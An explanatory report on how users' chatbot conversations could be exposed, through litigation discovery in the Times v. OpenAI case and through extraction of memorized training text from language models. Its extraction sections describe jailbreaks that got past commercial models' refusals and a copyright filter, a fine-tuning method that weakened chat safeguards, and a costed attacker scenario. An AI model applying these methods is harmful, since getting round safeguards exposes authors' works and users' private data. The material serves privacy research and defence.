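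OpenAI had a good point that the Times was being inconsistent. The Times had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chats with ChatExplorer, a tool that runs on OpenAI's models, by arguing that the law protects reporters' confidential work. Those chats had the same kind of private content as the ones the Times was asking for, but ChatGPT's users, unlike the Times, had no lawyers in court to defend theirs.

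A protective order binds the lawyers and experts who receive the logs, but it does not make their computers harder to break into, and each set of recipients gives a thief another place to try. The parties had already found a way to reduce this risk when the publishers inspected OpenAI's training data. OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could use laptops provided by the company, to keep the data under its control. The publishers later examined some chat logs there too. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and in November 2024 they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. Even so, this kind of access is much safer than sending copies to several law firms.

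### What de-identification leaves in

OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. The company told the court that the process is not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies, medical details or finances.

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing a month later, Wang called the redacted sample "unusable". OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but the publishers considered them obstruction. On 22 January OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions, though the publishers complained that these still covered some of their own names and web addresses.

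Whatever OpenAI's motive, the first version protected users better but was no good as evidence. The second is more useful because it contains more of what people wrote, including clues to who they are.

No one has published a test of how many people could be identified from the second version, but earlier work gives a rough idea. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the 650,000 people whose searches AOL released in 2006. The AI agents built by Ko and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues each named about a quarter of the people in small sets of de-identified text. OpenAI used the AOL case to argue against its own de-identification. The argument was self-serving, but the later research supports it.

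Those experiments used text rich in personal detail, and a single chat usually reveals less about someone than months of their searches. The sampling would also make it hard for a thief to look up a chosen person. If OpenAI holds 20 billion logs, the sample contains one in every thousand, so someone who has had a thousand conversations with ChatGPT would have about one in it.

Finding whoever happens to be identifiable would be easier. Suppose a cheap program discards the 99% of the sample that contains nothing personal, leaving 200,000 conversations. Lermen and colleagues' agents cost $1 to $4 per profile, so running them on the rest would cost $200,000 to $800,000. If the agents correctly named the writer of one conversation in twenty, the thief would have 10,000 people. That rate is a guess, but it is well below the rates in the experiments. The cost would be small for an intelligence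 service.

Removing more names from the sample would not prevent the kind of matching to named account histories that Pham and colleagues demonstrated, so it would be a poor substitute for keeping the sample separate from those histories.

### The publishers' account of OpenAI's storage

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its handling of evidence, as Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported. The motion, by News Plaintiffs (2026), is one side's argument, and many passages are blacked out. But it gives an unusually detailed public account of where an AI provider keeps its users' conversations, based largely on the sworn testimony of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco.

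The table combines the publishers' description with what OpenAI and the court have said.

| Copy | Contents | What happens if the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day tables | Recent logs in searchable form, including deleted chats | OpenAI removes it within 30 days |
| Compressed archive | Tens of billions of consumer logs | OpenAI's policy is to remove it within 30 days |
| Store created by the May 2025 order | Deleted and expired logs from April to September 2025 | It stays, because deletion is why it is there |
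| Research sets | 78 million and 10 million de-identified conversations | It probably stays |
| Litigation sample | 20 million de-identified conversations | It probably stays |

The 30-day tables would suit an intruder who expected to be caught quickly. The archive would take longer to copy, but compression does not keep files secret, so a thief could unpack it elsewhere. OpenAI may also encrypt it. The publishers say that OpenAI compressed consumer logs on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable for the lawsuit.

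Staff on Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on ChatGPT's reproduction of copyrighted text, assembled the research sets. According to the publishers, the set of 78 million existed by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's launch. On 9 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against such copying. That number matches the combined size of the two sets. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described the logs as "recently discovered" and reported that the two sides still had to agree on privacy protections.

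OpenAI's deletion rule exempts de-identified copies, so if someone asked ChatGPT about a medical problem in early 2023 and deleted the chat a year later, a copy may still be among the 78 million. The research sets are also easy to overlook, because people looking for users' chats would start with account histories and logs.

The most worrying part of the motion is the publishers' account of what happened to this set in 2026. In February OpenAI was still resisting their request for it, partly on privacy grounds. In May it told them the set had been available since April 2025 on a machine it had opened to their experts for inspecting training data. The publishers argue that OpenAI either buried the set there or did not realise it had handed it over. If OpenAI did not realise, then for a year people outside the company could open 78 million conversations that it believed it was withholding.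 Users were lucky that the publishers' experts apparently had not recognised the set either.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete chats after the order of 13 May. In August 2025 they gave the company a list of the 20 million conversations they wanted. By the time OpenAI produced the sample, more than a million of these were gone, and it substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The motion puts the total replaced at two million, but its two figures add up to only about 1.7 million.

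In response to the order, OpenAI probably saved many of the deleted chats but missed others, since it says it cannot restore what it lost. The publishers say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard, and took no steps. That seems too strong, because Wang wrote three days after making the order that OpenAI had already begun to take the necessary steps. In October 2025 the publishers themselves agreed to a document that mentions the segregated tables OpenAI created to comply.

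The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, said OpenAI had lied to the newspapers, the public and the court. Steven Lieberman, who represents the Daily News and several other papers, accused the company of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its data. In May 2025 OpenAI had told the court that it would need a custom-built system to search unpacked logs for particular text. The publishers say Monaco later testified that OpenAI already had such tools.

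In mid-August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest handovers of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers were presenting routine practice in a hard-fought case as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

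Copies of conversations are hard to track, whether or not the court rules that OpenAI misled anyone. Engineers make them to find faults, test filters, train models and answer lawyers, and each copy may have its own format, name and deletion schedule. OpenAI had strong reasons to give the court an accurate list, yet more than two years into the case the two sides were still arguing about which copies existed. After a theft, investigators would need that list within days to work out whose conversations the thief had taken. If the list left out a copy, they might not check whether anyone had opened that copy.

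### Police and other litigants

The Washington Post counted 12 court cases in its August 2026 review. It included only cases that cite chat logs, so the count does not measure how many demands providers receive from police and lawyers.

The number of cases is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. A police request usually concerns a suspect, but civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, can include the records of millions of people with no connection to the case. Wang's orders alone cover up to 108 million conversations. In California, music publishers suing Anthropic over copyright obtained a sample of five million records of prompts and replies. OpenAI points out that Anthropic offered that sample voluntarily, so the judge never had to weigh users' privacy against a company's objection.

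Stein's view that users voluntarily disclosed their chats could also matter in criminal cases, because it weakens the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument that police need a warrant to read them. US courts have traditionally given people less constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, although the Supreme Court has narrowed that rule for phone location records. Stein's ruling came in a civil case and does not settle what police may do.

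A foreign intelligence service could in principle use civil discovery by having a company it controls bring a lawsuit. Foreign state companies do sue in New York, and the publishers' motion cites a case that Russia's state-controlled Channel One brought in the same court. But the company would have to convince a judge that strangers' chats were relevant to its claim, and it would be acting in public for years. A state whose own law reaches a provider can use that law to get chats more quickly and quietly. Any other service would probably find it easier to steal a copy from a law firm or expert in someone else's lawsuit.

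## Extracting training text from deployed models

An intelligence service that could extract a conversation from a model trained on it would not have to steal the stored copy. Since 2020 researchers have recovered names, phone numbers and whole books from language models by prompting them. Nearly all of this text was already public, and the researchers could verify it in ways that a spy looking for private chats could not.

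### Why a model reproduces some of its training text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model could score perfectly on this task by memorizing every passage. Models don't have enough parameters for that, so they mostly learn patterns that help with many texts and memorize only some passages word for word.

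GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, could predict a small number of passages from its training set almost perfectly. Many researchers had assumed that large models memorized almost nothing, because the models predict new text nearly as well as training text. GPT-2's memorized passages were too few to stand out in its average error, which was only about 10% lower on training text than on other text.

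In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured what makes a language model likely to reproduce a passage from its training data. They gave models from the GPT-Neo family, whose training set is public, the start of a training passage (the *prefix*) and checked whether each model produced the exact next 50 tokens. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters raised the share of passages reproduced by about 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training set, but the rate rose steeply for those that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced 33% of the passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix.

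These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its whole training set. Good guessing explains only a few of the matches. GPT-2, which had a different training set, completed about 6% of the same passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Small changes to the prefix can matter as much as its length. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but continued "pi is 3.14159" with 799. If a tester fails to extract a text, the model may still have memorized it, and a different prefix might work.

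Repetition within a single document also makes a model more likely to memorize text. One page in GPT-2's training set listed the same Reddit links many times. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that appeared at least 33 times on that page, and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none of the tested links unless the researchers supplied part of the link.

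### How researchers measure extraction

In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known training text. The passage counts as extracted if the model reproduces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 English words. Shorter matches are poor evidence because a good model can guess a common phrase it has never seen. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose 50 after comparing new news articles with an older training set. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

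Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, showed that short completions are weaker evidence of memorization than long ones. They tested OLMo 2, whose training set is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that set and 5,000 from articles written later, which the model could not have memorized. When it had to supply only 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably good guesses. When it had to supply 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

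In the standard test the model always picks its most probable next token, so each text gets a single yes or no. Deployed chatbots usually pick at random according to the probabilities, and the same prompt can give a different output each time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the chance *p* that one try produces the text. The chance that *n* separate tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of getting the text at least once is

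1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000).

Hayes and colleagues describe a case where the model Pythia reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage correctly but ranked the correct 37th token second, so the standard test counted a failure. When Pythia sampled tokens at random from its predicted probabilities, it produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so six tries would have had about a 65% chance of producing it at least once.

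The probability that a model produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small drop in the probability of each token makes a long passage much less likely. If the model gives each correct token a 99% chance, it will produce a 50-token passage exactly in 61% of tries. At 90% per token the figure is 0.5%, and at 50% it is about one in a quadrillion.

The table shows how many tries an attacker needs for a 95% chance of success. The cost is based on 50 tokens per try at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, OpenAI's 2023 output price for one of its models, and excludes the prompt.

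| Chance per try | Tries needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 17 | Under 1 cent |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | $0.30 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | $300 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | $300,000 |

An intelligence service could afford the extraction in every row of this table. A provider might notice three billion copies of the same prompt, and could limit how many prompts each customer sends. Neither measure works if the intelligence service has its own copy of the model's parameters, and some companies publish their models' parameters for anyone to download.

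A model can memorize text that an attacker has no practical way to extract. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage from a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. By that test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making up to 100,000 tries per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would need about 3 × 10^21 tries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second.

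*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but these are averages for particular models and test methods.

### GPT-2: 604 passages from a model trained on web pages

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract training text from a large language model, GPT-2. They chose it because its training text came from the public web, so publishing the results would do little harm. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, some with no prompt and some prompted with a few words of web text.

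Picking out the memorized samples was harder. The team looked for text that was far more probable under GPT-2 than under a comparison program, such as a smaller model or file-compression software. A phrase that repeats over and over is easy for any of these programs to predict, but a particular phone number is probable only under a model that has memorized it. The team ranked three sets of samples by six such scores and took 100 highly ranked samples from each of the 18 combinations.

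"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) reports that 604 of 1,800 candidate passages generated by GPT-2 were real training text. The researchers searched the web for each passage, and OpenAI checked them against GPT-2's training set. With the best combination of methods for generating and selecting passages, 67 out of 100 candidates were real training text.

Most of the 604 were dull text such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation that appeared in only one training document.

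Some of the extracted text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from but remained in the model.

### ChatGPT: 10,000 passages for $200

GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Companies give chatbots further training to answer questions and decline some requests, and this seemed to stop them from reproducing training text. When Nasr and colleagues applied the older methods to the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to copied sequences of 50 tokens or more.

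The researchers then found an odd request that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and produce text resembling raw web pages. A small part of this text was copied word for word from the training set. OpenAI does not publish that set, so the team compiled 9 terabytes of web text that other developers had used for training and searched it for matches to the model's output. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in usage fees. The longest was more than 4,000 characters.

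The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized. They counted social media handles and web links as personal details, along with phone numbers, email and postal addresses, names and birthdays. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such details, 85.8% contained genuine ones.

The count of 10,000 is probably too low, because the automatic search covered only 9 terabytes of the web. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, while the automatic search had found 70. They estimated that someone with a bigger budget could extract hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, about a gigabyte of text. This is a rough estimate because it assumes ChatGPT would keep producing new text at the rate GPT-Neo did.

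A company that relied on the standard test would have missed this memorization. When the researchers gave ChatGPT passages they had already extracted from it, leaving out the last 50 tokens, it completed 3.5% of them. A related OpenAI model without the chat format completed 75%. The chat training had made the memorized text harder to find but had not removed it.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings in August 2023 and published them in November. Their request did not work on any other company's model. Cooper (2026) reports in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a later version of the work appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. That version added another method, which relied on OpenAI's service for *fine-tuning* its models, or training them further on a customer's own examples. One of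 the researchers used this service to weaken ChatGPT's chat training and extracted pieces of New York Times articles.

### Books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models on sale in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, and no other text from it, and asked it to continue. If the reply was close to the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused or announced the end of the book, or until they reached a fixed limit on requests.

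Each run's score is its *near-verbatim recall*, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order, counting only matching passages of at least 100 words and allowing for small errors. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
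| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book as soon as the researchers asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team used a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's restrictions. A program kept making random changes to the request until one version worked. Shorter replies also helped avoid refusals from Claude. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned an empty reply, but a few changes to the request and settings mostly got past it.

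GPT-4.1's safeguards were the most effective. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of matching text. But its refusals were inconsistent, and the same request could succeed after a delay. The researchers recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the companies on these figures, because they used different settings for each model and mostly report the best single run. They also chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized. Even then, most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude produced nearly complete copies of four of the 13 books, two of them still under copyright.

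The team also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the companies had trained all four models, and none of the models could continue even its opening. This supports the view that the other results came from memorization. The researchers told the companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the models when they checked again in December.

### Fine-tuning and the dispute over how much it extracts

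Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of books not in the fine-tuning examples. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, in unbroken runs of up to about 460 words.

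Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT study and the 2025 book experiments, disputes the headline finding. Liu and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it fell within any run of five matching words. They also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained, which gave common phrases many chances to match. The summaries followed the order of the original sentences and could contain phrases from them, although the team removed matches that also appeared in the prompt.

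Liu and colleagues' breakdown mostly supports Cooper on this point. In the tests on other authors' books, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of that, or about 3% of the book, was in runs of more than 50 words. Some books were exceptions. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of that length. In the current version of the paper, comparisons with unrelated books put chance matches well below the reported coverage. Fine-tuning therefore does bring out long memorized passages, though for most books it falls far short of a copy.

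An intelligence service could buy this kind of access through a front company, since fine-tuning is an ordinary commercial service. All the commercial models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, so the recall figures do not measure how well providers' current safeguards work.

### Why conversations are harder to extract than books

Popular books are unusually easy to extract because the training set is likely to contain many copies and quotations. Extraction can fail for less famous published books. *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, was the only one of Ahmed and colleagues' 13 books that none of the four models continued. The trade official's draft negotiating position would probably appear in a training set once, if at all, and the experiments on GPT-Neo suggest that a model rarely reproduces text that appears only once.

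A long session with a coding assistant may repeat the same password or project name dozens of times, much as the page of Reddit links repeated the same text. A password in such a session may therefore be at greater risk than a confession typed once. GPT-2 also went through its training set about 12 times, and each pass gives a model another chance to memorize a passage.

The need for a prefix is another obstacle. The book researchers knew how each book began, but an intelligence service that already has the first 50 tokens of an official's prompt probably has the rest. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested what happens without a prefix, using three models with public training sets. After prompts taken from the start of training documents, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were complete copies of training text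 at least 50 tokens long. After ordinary sentences, at most 3 were. With no prompt, or just one common word, the models often copied as much as they did after real prefixes, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates.

An attacker who doesn't know what is in the training set can still extract some memorized text by generating a large amount of output. Nasr and colleagues did this with GPT-Neo, prompting it with random snippets of Wikipedia and generating several hundred billion tokens. They recovered about 35% of the passages that the standard test had identified as memorized, but they could not choose which passages came out.

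The attacker must then distinguish real secrets from invented ones. The research teams could check their results against OpenAI's training set for GPT-2, 9 terabytes of web text for ChatGPT, and the books themselves. Without OpenAI's help and the web searches, the GPT-2 team could not have told which third of their best candidates were wrong. Models also combine unrelated facts. One GPT-2 sample described a real murder from 2013 but attributed it to a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting. An intelligence service that extracted a story about an official's affair or debts could not tell from the text alone whether the model had memorized it or made it up.

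Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to verify an extracted phone or card number by other means, and a thief can try a password. An intelligence service could check a name, employer and travel date against stolen personnel or hotel records it holds. A fragment that matched several of those records would be worth investigating even without the original conversation.

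## Whether a secret told to a chatbot can be recovered from a later model

The extraction experiments recovered whatever text a model happened to have memorized, but an intelligence service usually wants specific information. Suppose the trade official asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions Copper Heron, the ministry's code name for its plan if the talks fail. The official uses the name once, and the account's settings let the provider train its next model on the chat. A foreign service with an ordinary account then tries to extract the name from that model.

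### What the attacker must know, guess and verify

The attacker first needs to know which model to query. Providers do not announce which chats they used to train which model, and a chat from this year might be used for several models or none. It would also help to prompt the model with the text that came just before the secret. An intelligence service that had read the official's other emails might imitate that text, but it would not have the exact wording.

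An attacker trying to recover a code name from a later model has to guess it. If a ministry makes code names by pairing two words from a list of 2,000, there are 4 million possible names. An attacker who can see the probabilities the model assigns to words can calculate how likely it is to produce each name. Many chatbots return only text, so the attacker would have to collect a large number of replies and look for names that appear unusually often.

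The hardest part is verifying that the plan's name is real, because a model can also invent a plausible pair of words. Even the right name reveals nothing about the plan unless the model also memorized the surrounding text. The name would still be useful to an intelligence service that has other stolen documents to search for it.

### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

Developers can test for this risk with *canaries*, made-up secrets that they insert into the training data and then try to recover. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a way to score the result, which they called *exposure*. The tester lists every possible secret of the same format, orders them by the probability the model gives each one, and finds the rank of the true secret:

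exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so if the model ranks the true number first, the number's exposure is log2 of a billion, or about 29.9 bits. If the true number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 bits, and an attacker who tries numbers in the model's order will reach it on the thousandth attempt. Each extra bit halves the guesses an attacker needs. A model that has learned nothing about the number will typically rank it about halfway down, which gives an exposure of 1 bit. Copper Heron is one of 4 million possible names, so its maximum exposure is 21.9 bits.

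In one test, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model ranked the true number as the most likely of a billion possibilities. Someone who typed the opening words and took the most likely next digit each time would still have missed it, because the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit. A search program that tried the most probable partial numbers first could recover a number like this in about 100,000 queries.

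To check whether real secrets behave like planted ones, Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which a US regulator had published. The emails contained ten credit card and social security numbers, and the search program recovered three.

These training sets were tiny, and the models went through them many times. The official's case is closer to the team's test of Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The team inserted random phrases between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences. Phrases inserted only once showed no sign of memorization. A phrase inserted 10,000 times became about 1,000 times more probable than a random phrase that had not been inserted, but the search program still could not have found it. However, Smart Compose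 had only millions of parameters, and larger models memorize more.

### Whether training covers the user's own words

In the first stage of training, a model usually learns to predict every token of a text. When developers later fine-tune it on chats, they often score only its predictions of the assistant's replies and use the user's words as context. The official typed the name Copper Heron and the reply repeated it, so fine-tuning on that chat would train the model to predict the name even if only the replies were scored.

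Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested both situations at OpenAI. In one task, which closely resembles the official's, the model turns a rough email into a formal one that includes a four-digit code. In another, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify questions from bank customers. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 repeats when the customer's message contained the code, but it reached the maximum within 16 repeats when the researchers blanked the code out of the message and left it in the reply.

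When the code is in the message, a model can predict it by copying, so training does little to make the model memorize it. This suggests that one mention of Copper Heron in a prompt is fairly safe if the provider trains only on replies. But ordinary data handling could remove that protection. A privacy filter might delete the name from the prompt and miss it in the reply, or a program might cut the start of a long chat to fit a length limit. In either case, the model would have to predict a name missing from its input, as in the riskier version of the experiment.

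Exposure also depended on when the code appeared in training. When the adjustments to the model stayed the same size, eight appearances late in training gave a median exposure of 13.3 bits, compared with 3.7 for eight early ones. When the adjustments shrank over time, as they do in many training runs, late appearances gave 1.3 bits and early ones 8.8. Adding other canaries could also raise a code's exposure. The researchers caution that these results do not measure the risk to real private records.

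They also tested codes that appeared only once, using a model that reads screenshots. With the code hidden from the input, its median exposure was 4.1 bits out of a possible 14.3, which corresponds to a rank of about 1,160 among 20,000 candidates. This exposure is far too low to reveal the code, but it could help an attacker who already has a shortlist. With ten candidates, the true one would rank first nearly 60% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A service that already suspected Copper Heron from another source might therefore use a model to support its suspicion.

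Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models leak names that occurred only in their input. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, then supplied the 50 tokens before a person's name. A model with about 1 billion parameters reproduced less than one name on average. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, it reproduced about 46 names, only 14 of them different. The same model had reproduced 15 different names before fine-tuning, so common names and good guesses probably explain much of the result.

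### Extracting dialogues from task bots

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of stealing chats from a model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on 8,438 dialogues about booking restaurants, hotels and trains. At each turn, the bot writes a short structured summary of what the user wants, such as a restaurant's name, a time and the number of people. The researchers tried to recover these summaries but not the users' own words, because they reasoned that the bot had never learned to produce those words.

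In the first attack, the researchers prompted the bot with only the phrase that opens a summary and collected 10,000 outputs. Simple random sampling produced 336 different summaries that matched the training data, about 14% of all the different summaries it produced. The researchers then ranked the outputs by how likely each was to come from the training data and kept the top 100. With existing ranking methods, at most 26 of the 100 were genuine. Their own method raised this to 42, so more than half of the top 100 were still wrong.

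In the second attack, the researchers gave the bot part of a real summary and asked for the rest. In the best case, more than 70% of the top-ranked completions were genuine, and so were all the individual details in them. An attacker who already knew some of the official's plans would be in this position.

These figures overstate how dangerous the attack would be for a code name. A summary counted as correct if it matched part of any real one, so "a train on Friday for two people" qualified. The data set contained only 4,510 different details, many of them common.

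The experiment also shows how one mention can become several training examples, because the bot's summary carries earlier details forward. A restaurant that the user names in the first of ten turns appears in ten examples. A provider that builds one training example from each reply would repeat an early mention of Copper Heron in the same way, although in OpenAI's experiments repeating a secret that stayed visible in the prompt added little.

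### Telling a memorized secret from a guess

*Membership inference* means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most methods rely on models giving higher probabilities to text they were trained on. But a model also gives high probabilities to ordinary text it was not trained on.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how much these tests help an attacker. They took 1,000 passages that each appeared once in GPT-Neo's training set, gave the 1.3-billion-parameter version the first 50 tokens of each, and had it generate 20 candidate endings per passage. They then used eleven scoring methods to pick the ending most likely to be correct. Even though the passages came from a benchmark whose designers had chosen fairly easy ones, the best method was right only 51% of the time, hardly better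 than choosing the most probable ending (50.8%).

Membership inference was more useful for deciding whether to trust the top guess. The best method compared the ending's probability after the real opening with its probability alone. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong guesses, it accepted 41% of the right ones.

If half of the guesses are right to begin with, about nine in ten that pass this test are correct. Code names are much harder to guess. If only one guess in 1,000 were right, the same test would pass about 120 wrong names for each right one. An attacker would then need outside evidence, such as a second document that mentions the name.

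### Rare strings in fine-tuning data

Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models with three passes through Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained phone numbers the team would try to extract. They then gave each model the text before each number and checked whether it produced the exact number.

| Model | One copy of the email in the training data | Two copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
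| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 94.4% |

The rates for a single copy are alarming, but the test favoured the attacker, who had the exact text before each number. Enron's emails have also been public for about two decades, so the models may have seen some of the numbers before this training. Still, the result suggests that a unique secret is at much greater risk in a small fine-tuning set than in a huge general training set.

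In the test with GPT-Neo passages, the share of correct endings rose with model size, from about 20% for a model with 125 million parameters to 71% for a related one with 6 billion. Fine-tuning had a less consistent effect in the hospital experiments, where a model with 12 billion parameters reproduced 51 names before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards.

### Removing duplicates and personal details

Removing duplicates makes repeated text harder to extract. In the Enron test, going from five copies to one cut the extraction rate by about half for both models. Removing duplicates does not protect a name that appears only once, and it may miss a name that several colleagues use in different emails, because those emails are not copies.

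A provider can also delete sensitive details before training. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that marks such details in text. It recognises eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, private web links, identifying dates, and credentials such as passwords. On a large artificial benchmark, it found 98% of the tokens it should have marked.

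The filter missed more sensitive details when the surrounding text didn't identify them. In another set of artificial examples, it found 86% of details that followed an explanation such as "my home number is", but 58% of those that stood alone. For passwords and other credentials, the figures were 71% and 36%. *RedactionBench* (2026) gave the filter a mean score of 0.78 on legal documents, 0.59 on government documents and 0.23 on computer logs.

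None of the eight categories covers code names. Copper Heron is two ordinary words that do not identify a person, so the filter would probably leave it unchanged. An organisation could fine-tune the filter to catch its own code names, but it would have to give someone a list of them. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the tool does not guarantee anonymity.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one chat, and let M be the training process. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

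Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without the official's chat has a one in 4 million chance of ranking Copper Heron first. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding the chat can multiply that chance by at most 2.7, which keeps it below one in a million. With ε = 8, the chance could rise by a factor of up to about 3,000, to roughly one in 1,300. The guarantee also weakens if the secret is in several chats. If five colleagues each mention the name, the maximum multiplier at ε = 1 rises from 2.7 to e^5, or about 148.

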